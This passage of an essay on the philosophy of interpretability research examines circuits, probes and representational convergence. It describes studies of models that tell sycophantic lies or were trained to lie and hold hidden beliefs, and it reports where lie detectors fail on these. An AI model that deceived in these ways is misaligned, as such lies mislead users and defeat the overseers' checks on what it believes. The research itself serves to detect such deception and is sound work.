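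To check that their search could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two rules. The models had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after a different cue. In six of these models, deleting components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same search found circuits that overlapped by 21 per cent between rules, compared with 79 per cent within a rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

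These circuits are less of a problem for a realist than they first appear, because several sets of connections can each be enough for copying. The accounts conflict only when a researcher says that one set is the mechanism and the others are not. Makou and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the variety: the search is unstable, several small circuits are each sufficient, and the model itself has redundant pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two, but their results don't show whether the model has independent pathways.

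How well the evidence supports a circuit also depends on how finely the circuit is described. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. The evidence may therefore support a claim about which components matter without supporting one about their exact connections.

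The copying results come from one family of models. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits transferred well between bands, but its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. The team did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so specialised mechanisms might still exist at those levels.

### How many neurons does it take?

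Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks a similar question about small groups of neurons. The paper starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. A large model correctly solved a riddle whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different group would have the same effect.

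Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group. He asked questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model must identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". He then replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, replacing four neurons was enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

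In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, perhaps because fewer neurons were then needed to change the answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 points and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any five neurons will then reverse it, and many pairs of fives don't overlap. If the lead is 7 points, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. Real neurons contribute unequal amounts, but Yavuz found that their effects roughly added up. So whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. The link with confidence is tentative, because he chose the dividing line between confident and less confident cases after seeing some of the results.

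An experiment on capital cities is more worrying for anyone who wants to say what a group of neurons does. Yavuz gave a small model ten questions, each with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected 12 neurons partly by measuring the effect of setting them to zero. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the other by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

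Setting the neurons to zero and swapping in their values from another question give different results because the activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size was about 2.5 and their typical variation about 0.1, so swapping puts back almost the same number, while zeroing removes something the model relies on. There is no sign that the neurons hold anything about Paris, but a researcher who had only set them to zero could easily have called them "capital city" neurons.

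This is a pilot study by a single author, with at most 11 usable multi-step questions per model. Yavuz also found that activations from an unrelated question considerably reduced the correct answer's lead, so part of the *Lion King* effect is disruption rather than a push towards "Simba". He cites a larger study by Chen and colleagues (2026), who also found structurally different circuits for the same task in language models, including one in which no single connection was essential.

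### Dictionaries

The same problem affects the features that sparse autoencoders find, because the apparent meaning of a dictionary item can depend on the other items in the dictionary. In the film review example, (1, 0) could be labelled "favourable opinion" because the dictionary also contained (1, 1). A dictionary without (1, 1) can express the activation (5, 4) as 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which also uses two items. But (1, 0) then appears in every review, so the label would be wrong.

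In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different dictionaries when only the random starting values changed. In one case, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items for part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the items were shared. They recommended treating such a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

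The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, and an automated procedure rated the resulting items about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because an untrained network still receives real text, and its activations still depend on the words. An interpretable item is therefore not by itself evidence of something the network has learned. Researchers need to compare it with what the same method finds in an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes.

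A realist can respond by believing only in items that turn up repeatedly or whose effects survive intervention. The low overlap still counts against the strong feature hypothesis, which Smith rejected on other grounds.

### When any translation is allowed

Causal abstraction requires interventions on an algorithm to match interventions on the network, which seemed to make it a stricter test than interpretability. The researcher also has to choose how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

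The exclusive-or table shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose one layer's activation is 7, 2, 9 and 4 for the table's four rows, in that order. A researcher who favours the either-but-not-both method can write a translation table on which 7 means "not at least one, not both", 2 and 9 mean "at least one, not both", and 4 means "at least one, and both". To copy "at least one" from the third row into the first, the researcher looks up the new combination, "at least one, not both", and puts 9 or 2 into the network. The network then outputs "yes", as the method predicts.

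A researcher who favours the one-alone method can write another table in which 9 means "only the first", 2 means "only the second", and 7 and 4 mean "neither alone". Copying "only the first" from the third row into the first also produces 9 and the answer "yes". If an intervention requires a combination that no input produces, the researcher can assign it any unused number that leads to the right answer. Both methods then pass every test, because all the logic is in the translation tables. The researcher can make such a table reversible just by adding a variable that distinguishes activations with the same meaning.

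The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The inputs must be listable, as texts are. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and perform the task correctly. Interventions can use only values that some input or earlier swap can produce.

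A translation can be proved to exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks to act as translations. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task checks the order in which the names are repeated. With a sufficiently complex translation, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly under intervention on examples not used to train the translation, even when the models still had random weights and could not do the task.

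Complex translations did not always succeed. In another experiment, a small network had to compare four groups of numbers, and one proposed algorithm began by copying the first group. Translations between this algorithm and the network never scored above about 50 per cent, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists. Sutter and colleagues think their translation networks were too small to find it. They also describe the translation in their proof as "a form of extreme overfitting", because it requires complete information about the network and its activations.

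They compare their result with the older worry that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. The result can also be compared with Newman's objection to Russell, though they do not make that comparison. Russell had suggested that we learn only the structure of the unobservable world from science. Newman replied that if we know only its structure, we know hardly more than how many things it contains. For example, the claim that some relation ranks four people from first to fourth must be true, because we can list their names in any order and let the list define the relation.

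The same objection applies to Ramsey sentences, such as the one about balloons. If any class counts as a property, a Ramsey sentence that gets the observations right is true as long as the world contains enough things. Similarly, if any translation counts, to claim that there is a translation on which this network runs this algorithm is to claim little more than that the network gives the right answers and keeps its inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues' translations must also give the right results under intervention, so the parallel isn't exact. But in both cases, the claim is too easy to satisfy because there are no limits on what counts as a property or a translation.

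### Limiting the translations

Some philosophers answer Newman by requiring the properties to be natural ones, such as charge, rather than arbitrary classes. Researchers can likewise restrict the translations, and they usually allow only linear ones, which match each variable to directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this choice. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. A match with a linear translation is therefore evidence about what the model has learned, unlike a match with the most complex translation.

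Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks do not represent every concept linearly, as a direction. Allowing only linear translations may therefore miss some concepts, but allowing more complex ones requires a principled limit on complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of none. Researchers working on probes have tried several remedies, including measuring how much a probe could memorise and measuring the length of its description. The second remedy fits Dennett's criterion, but people still have to agree on how to measure length.

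Restricting the translations makes the test informative, but more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux and colleagues used simple translations, in which ranges of activations stood for "yes" or "no", and still found 159 matches.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This gives the right answer for the layer that holds x₁ and x₂, because any network that fits the description in terms of x₁ and x₂ also fits the one in terms of u and v, as long as linear translations are allowed.

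Under their definition, the question of whether two networks run the same algorithm has no answer until someone specifies how detailed the algorithm should be and which translations are allowed. If an interpretation treats the whole network as a single step from input to output, every network with the same outputs implements it, but if it specifies every weight, only one network does. Sun and Toneva treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as the extreme case, in which all translations are allowed and interpretations can't be used to distinguish networks.

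They also propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is. It starts by making variants of each network, for example by altering components that don't belong to its circuit. In each round, the test scores one point if the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and another point if the same is true of the second network. The result is

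1 − |points / rounds − 1|.

If the networks run different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so a hundred rounds give 200 points and a result of 0. If they run the same algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so the same number of rounds should give about 100 points and a result near 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that look for duplicates by counting. The test can therefore detect similar algorithms as well as identical ones.

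This test helps to distinguish interpretations that differ only in wording from those that compete, but it can't rule out the competing ones. A single network can implement two interpretations that are not equivalent in general, as Méloux and colleagues' networks did. For language models, researchers must also identify the circuit before running the test, because otherwise they don't know which components they can safely alter. If the search for a circuit can return many different ones, the result might depend on which one they choose.

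### Naming the responsible part in advance

A selective realist doesn't need a unique description of the whole network, only a part responsible for the behaviour that someone can identify in advance. The obvious choice is the part that all the valid circuits share. But in Makou and colleagues' largest model, the connections found in all five conditions achieved only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions achieved nearly all of it. So a realist who insists on indispensable parts may be left with too little to explain the behaviour.

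Realism does better at a coarser level of description. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described how language models copy repeated text. Some components attend to the previous word, and induction heads use this to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Makou and colleagues found components of both kinds disproportionately in the part that all conditions share. In the largest model, that part contained all 25 components with an induction head's typical attention pattern. A realist who named this mechanism in 2022 would have been right, but would mostly have been wrong to take the connections from a single search to be the mechanism. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the connections that most of the searches select.

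Yavuz also chose his groups of neurons in advance, using one wording of each question, and then tested them on other wordings. For the multi-step questions, the subsets that had the strongest effects with the original wording also had the strongest effects with the new ones. The same neurons had much weaker effects on different questions, which suggests that they were related to the particular question.

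But the neurons for capital cities passed a similar test. The group Yavuz had chosen with the first ten questions reduced the lead of the correct answer by 24 per cent on ten new ones, although it seemed to hold nothing about any particular city. The result was what one would expect if these neurons mattered again, but it did not support the claim that they stored the names of capitals. To test that claim, he had to replace the neurons' values with ones from other questions.

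## Does a description that fits tested behaviour hold in new conditions?

A description can pass a test on new cases and still be wrong if a rival description predicts the same result, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed. To decide between them, researchers need conditions in which the two descriptions predict different results.

Researchers have run many tests of truth probes in new conditions. They train these probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and some hope the probes will show whether the model believes what it says.

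### True or widely believed?

Suppose a truth probe correctly classifies 1,000 new statements, including "Paris is in France" (true) and "penguins can fly" (false). The probe's direction might track truth, as a realist may conclude, or it might track what people widely believe, since most people believe the true statements on the list and reject the false ones. A researcher can test which it tracks by adding 100 common misconceptions, such as "bats are blind", which are false but widely believed.

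| Statements | Correct if the direction tracks truth | Correct if it tracks common belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on which truth and belief coincide | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 common misconceptions | 100 | 0 |
| all 1,100 | 100% | 91% |

Misconceptions distinguish a direction for truth, which marks them all as false, from a direction for common belief, which marks them all as true. Someone who saw only the overall score of 91 per cent might attribute the errors to noise. Testing another 10,000 ordinary statements wouldn't help tell the two directions apart, because truth and common belief would coincide on those too.

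The probe is equally useful for sorting statements like the first 1,000 either way. An instrumentalist who claims only this makes no prediction about the misconceptions, while the realist makes one that could be wrong.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists common belief, and the beliefs of a person mentioned in the text, among the things a truth probe might pick up. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why such confusions are hard to avoid. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled to train or test a probe, so they can't use "humans have free will". Settled statements that are true are usually also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners. Misconceptions separate truth from popular belief, but researchers rely on experts to identify them, so a probe that tracked expert opinion would also pass a test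 based on misconceptions.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. It should be coherent, so that a model that believes Paris is in France disbelieves that Paris is not in France, however the statements are worded. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and job applicants. And the model should use it to determine its output.

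Herrmann and Levinstein want these standards to identify something in the model that works like a belief and is useful to the people studying the model. They think it would probably not be very useful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets the standards. The standard of use is a claim about what affects the model's output, which is what a realist wants to know, even though the appeal to usefulness sounds instrumentalist.

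The standards grew out of an earlier failure, reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods of reading a model's beliefs, one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and the other by Collin Burns and colleagues. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. Their probes classified over 80 per cent of a set of common facts correctly, but only 40 to 60 per cent once Levinstein and Herrmann added negated versions, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes met the standard of accuracy on the original statements without being coherent.

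### How far truth probes transfer

Later studies usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32 onward. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." One would expect this if the early layers represented only whether the city and the country belong together, since in a true negated statement they don't. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, so the claim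 that a direction tracks truth can be wrong at one layer and much more plausible at another.

Even in the later layers, probes generalised poorly to longer statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on shorter lists mostly failed to detect it. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and can't rule out that statement length affected the results.

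Larger models may do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the lesson drawn from the 2023 failure and suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the 2025 study found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to broad collections of exam and trivia questions.

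Rewording questions can also make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" that scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. On 106 questions reworded in three ways, including translation into another language and back, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models tested.

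Such a probe may have learned something about the wording, or the model itself may stop separating true from false when the wording is unusual. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on altered text. They added typos, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. On a set of simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with the original wording, and the scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Results were similar for other models and sets of questions. The scores also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the decline. The failures therefore seem to come partly from the models themselves.

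### Different kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some directions that track truth in many subjects and others that track it in only a few. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

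But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model changed its answer to agree with the expert. The change is some evidence that the model had information against its second answer, though a model might also change its answer because it treats experts as reliable.

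The probes scored about as badly, at 0.55, when the user had told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this test because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked factual truth should therefore score near 0, and one that tracked honesty should score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither description.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it. However, the probe's training data included every kind of lie, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. The general direction also did badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Steering along the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse.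 The model may therefore not rely on the most uniform direction.

Role-play comes closer to the test with misconceptions, because a character can sincerely believe something false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They used truth probes to score false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light waves. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these falsehoods scored 0.43. True statements that people already believed at the time scored 0.86. The role-play training had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05.

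So the model could talk like Darwin without the probe's output simply matching Darwin's beliefs. But 0.43 is well above 0, and the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Few people now believe in the ether, so the result doesn't show how the probe would classify today's misconceptions.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model defends high-scoring statements more often, as it should if a high score means that it treats a statement as true. They had the model assert a falsehood in character and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by about 7 per cent of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it supports the realist's reading because the researchers had not trained the probe to predict whether the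 model would defend a statement.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, are less encouraging. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tried eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Sturgeon and colleagues had put prepared statements in the user's message, whereas these were the models' own answers. A probe may track truth better in what a model reads than in what it writes.

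### Kepler's orbits without Newton's law

Similar doubts apply to claims about what a whole network has learned. Johannes Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would be. Isaac Newton's mechanics explained those laws and also applied to other problems, such as calculating forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics or only rules for that one task.

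They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the network used Newton's mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They trained it further on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

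They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

in which the distance doesn't appear at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. The network also did badly on 100 invented tasks based on those quantities. It often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for very similar ones.

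A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should do more than predict orbits accurately, and this one failed the further tests. This doesn't refute realism about networks, because saying that a network contains a collection of narrow rules is also a claim about what is really in it. Vafa and colleagues make such a claim when they write that the network has recovered "piecemeal heuristics", though elsewhere they say more cautiously that it behaves as if it had them.

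As Vafa and colleagues point out, the test measures how a network learns, not what its activations already encode. A realist might object that a network could therefore represent a quantity and still fail to use it for a new task. In earlier experiments, researchers had found and edited an Othello network's internal representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained other Othello networks further to output the whole board. These networks often got some squares wrong, but the boards they produced still had the correct set of legal moves. The networks may have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

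The orbit test may also require something the network could not have learned from its data. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so little about the mass can be inferred from the planet's positions. The comparison model had the masses. Lacking them could explain why the network misjudged the size of the forces, but it explains less convincingly why each sample gave a different formula.

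The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the finding but says the reason for the failure remains unclear. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a different kind of network after building Newton's laws of motion into it. So the failure probably depends on the type of network and how researchers train it.

### What observation and intervention can support

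Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes questions about what occurs together, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before. The scheme applies to a truth probe as follows.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
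|---|---|---|
| Observation: do readings along the direction go with truth? | one can read truth off this layer | whether the model uses it |
| Intervention: does changing the reading change how often the model answers truthfully? | the change has this average effect on the prompts tested | whether the model normally works this way, or would on other prompts |
| Counterfactual: would a different reading have made this false answer true? | the reading made the difference in this case | whether it would do so in other cases |

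Observation can't show that the model uses the direction, because something else may affect both the reading and the answer. For example, a statement's familiarity might both raise the reading and make the model more likely to answer correctly.

Averages can also hide an intervention's effects on individual prompts. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions truthfully, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention may have corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 20. Researchers can find out which by running each prompt with and without the intervention. It is harder to test a claim such as "the model would have told the truth if it had represented this statement as false", because the researcher has to change that representation while keeping everything else the same, and say what "everything else" includes. Joshi and colleagues think such claims are mostly impossible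 to verify at present.

A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. Some of this gap may come from loose but conventional uses of words such as "encodes".

An intervention can also work for a reason other than the one the researcher gives. When Yavuz set the neurons he was studying to zero, the model got worse at naming capitals, but only because it relied on values that hardly varied between questions. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering direction may mix several concepts or use a shortcut that isn't part of the model's normal computation.

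For example, suppose a network with three units doubles the second unit's value, adds the third's, and recommends a film if the total is positive. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every review, so normally only the third affects the recommendation. A researcher who doesn't know this measures the reviewer's opinion by adding the first two units' values, which means reading along the direction (1, 1, 0).

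| Review | Activation | Reading along (1, 1, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| hostile | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| favourable, after subtracting (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| sarcastic | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The probe classifies the ordinary reviews correctly, and subtracting (1, 1, 0) from the favourable review changes the output as the researcher predicted. But the subtraction works by activating the second unit, the kind of dormant pathway that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned about, so the result doesn't show that the network uses this direction. If the first unit responds to words of praise and the third to the reviewer's real opinion, the probe will classify a sarcastic review as favourable although the network doesn't recommend the film.

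Joshi and colleagues suggest supporting the stronger claim that a model represents a concept along some direction by checking that the direction works on other kinds of data and that intervening on it affects only what it should. Ideally, these interventions would also combine with the rest of the model's computation in the way causal abstraction requires.

### Scope and lie detection

Stein's instrumentalist wants a theory to cover untried cases too, and so would be as dissatisfied as a realist with a truth probe that fails on negations or misconceptions. Most truth probes so far seem to fall short of this shared aim. Their failures are evidence against narrow tools and hasty realist claims, but they don't support either philosophy over the other.

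People can still disagree about whether to train a probe on more kinds of data, as Ying and colleagues did, or to find out what its direction responds to and use that to predict where the probe will fail. The pragmatic researchers at Google DeepMind judge methods by their success on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, if the proxy contains no misconceptions, success on it doesn't rule out that the direction tracks common belief.

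An instrumentalist can accept this reply, since Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability is about which structure the evidence can recover, "not about what entities exist". Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A realist will add that one filing was magnetised all along, but both sides have a reason to test the filings with a magnet.

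Whether a probe still works in new conditions matters when people use it to detect deception. A model that says something false may be mistaken, and it lies only if it represents the statement as false. A lie detector therefore has to track what the model represents as true, even where this differs from the facts or from popular opinion. Confirmed lies are also hard to obtain for testing, because a researcher has to know what the model believes. Many tests therefore use models that were told to lie, and a detector that works on these may not work on a model that lies without being told to.

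*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector on models told to lie and on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Across 31 models told to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The other test used 13 models whose hidden beliefs Cooney had verified by reading their written reasoning and testing them on further tasks. On these, the detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the models' words did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers counted equally. This result overstates how well the judge works, because the method of verification favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

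Simple methods that don't read activations can also detect lies fairly well. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.82 from asking models whether their own statements were truthful. It had trained some of these models to lie. The best method it tried, asking a model trained to be more honest, scored 0.88. The tested models had not learned to defend their lies in every context, so the scores may not carry over to models that have.

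A probe can still be useful when it flags possible deception, since people can then investigate. A negative result is weaker evidence, especially if nobody has tested the probe on the relevant kind of deception.

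## Do different models arrive at the same concepts, and are they the world's?

An accurate description of a network doesn't show that the network is right about the world. A language model may really encode Sydney as Australia's capital, for example. To find out whether networks' representations are true of the world, researchers have compared separately trained models. A realist can argue that if these models come to represent things alike, the cause is probably the structure of the world, just as two travellers who have never met but draw the same map of an island have most likely both been there. But the travellers may have copied the same atlas, and the models may have learned from the same sources.

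### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave this argument its best-known form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They surveyed evidence that networks with different designs and tasks were representing data in increasingly similar ways. They also compared vision models, which learn from images, with language models, which learn from text, and found that larger models of the two kinds matched more closely in which things they represented as similar. Because a picture of a dog and a sentence about the dog are two views of the same world, Huh and colleagues conjectured that models trained on images or text will end up with similar representations of that world. The name refers to Plato's view that ordinary things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

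According to the Platonic hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, roughly an account of how often different events occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of images and text have similar representations, but objects that how often events occur together is a fact about the world, not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Knowledge of those frequencies would be a representation, but the Platonic hypothesis doesn't specify what form that knowledge would take. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

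### Measuring similarity

Nobody can compare two models' activations number by number, because one model may use 768 numbers for each item and another 4,096, and the first number in one need not correspond to the first in the other. Researchers compare relations between items instead. The main measure in this debate is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, one finds the k other items with the most similar activations in each model, and counts how many are on both lists:

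sᵢ = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the first model, B(i) is the same for the second, and the bars mean "the number of items in". The overall score is the average of sᵢ over all items.

In an invented example, a vision model sees six pictures and a language model reads their captions.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Two nearest in both models |
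|---|---|---|---|
| cat | fox | dog | dog, fox |
| dog | fox | cat | cat, fox |
| fox | cat | dog | cat, dog |
| car | van | van | van, bus |
| van | car | bus | car, bus |
| bus | van | van | car, van |

With k = 1, the models give the same nearest neighbour only for the car and the bus, so the score is 2/6, or about 0.33. With k = 2, they give the same two neighbours for every item, so the score is 1. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they differ on whether a cat is more like a fox or a dog. If the two models' neighbours were unrelated, the expected score would be k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, or 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

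Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of items. Moving all the vehicles further from the animals in one model would leave every item's neighbours the same but could change the CKA score.

### What the tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. CKA gives even unrelated activations a positive score, which grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is how many numbers each activation contains and n is the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

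To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gave a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

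Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but for mutual nearest neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that as models improve, they converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

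In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is mostly about broad categories. Ten neighbours are almost 1 per cent of 1,024 items, so two models can share many of them by grouping animals with animals, as they do in the example when k = 2. With more pictures to choose from, each model can find closer neighbours. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

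When Koepke and colleagues increased the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, so the two models share something. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The vision-language score remained stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the set.

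The trend towards more agreement may also have stopped. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer matched vision models more closely. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the language models predict text. They held the vision models fixed, so they did not test what happens when both kinds improve together.

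To test whether the captions left out too much of what the pictures showed, the researchers tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250. They then ranked all pairs of pictures by how far apart each model placed them. On this measure, agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so the models do not simply agree on categories and disagree inside them.

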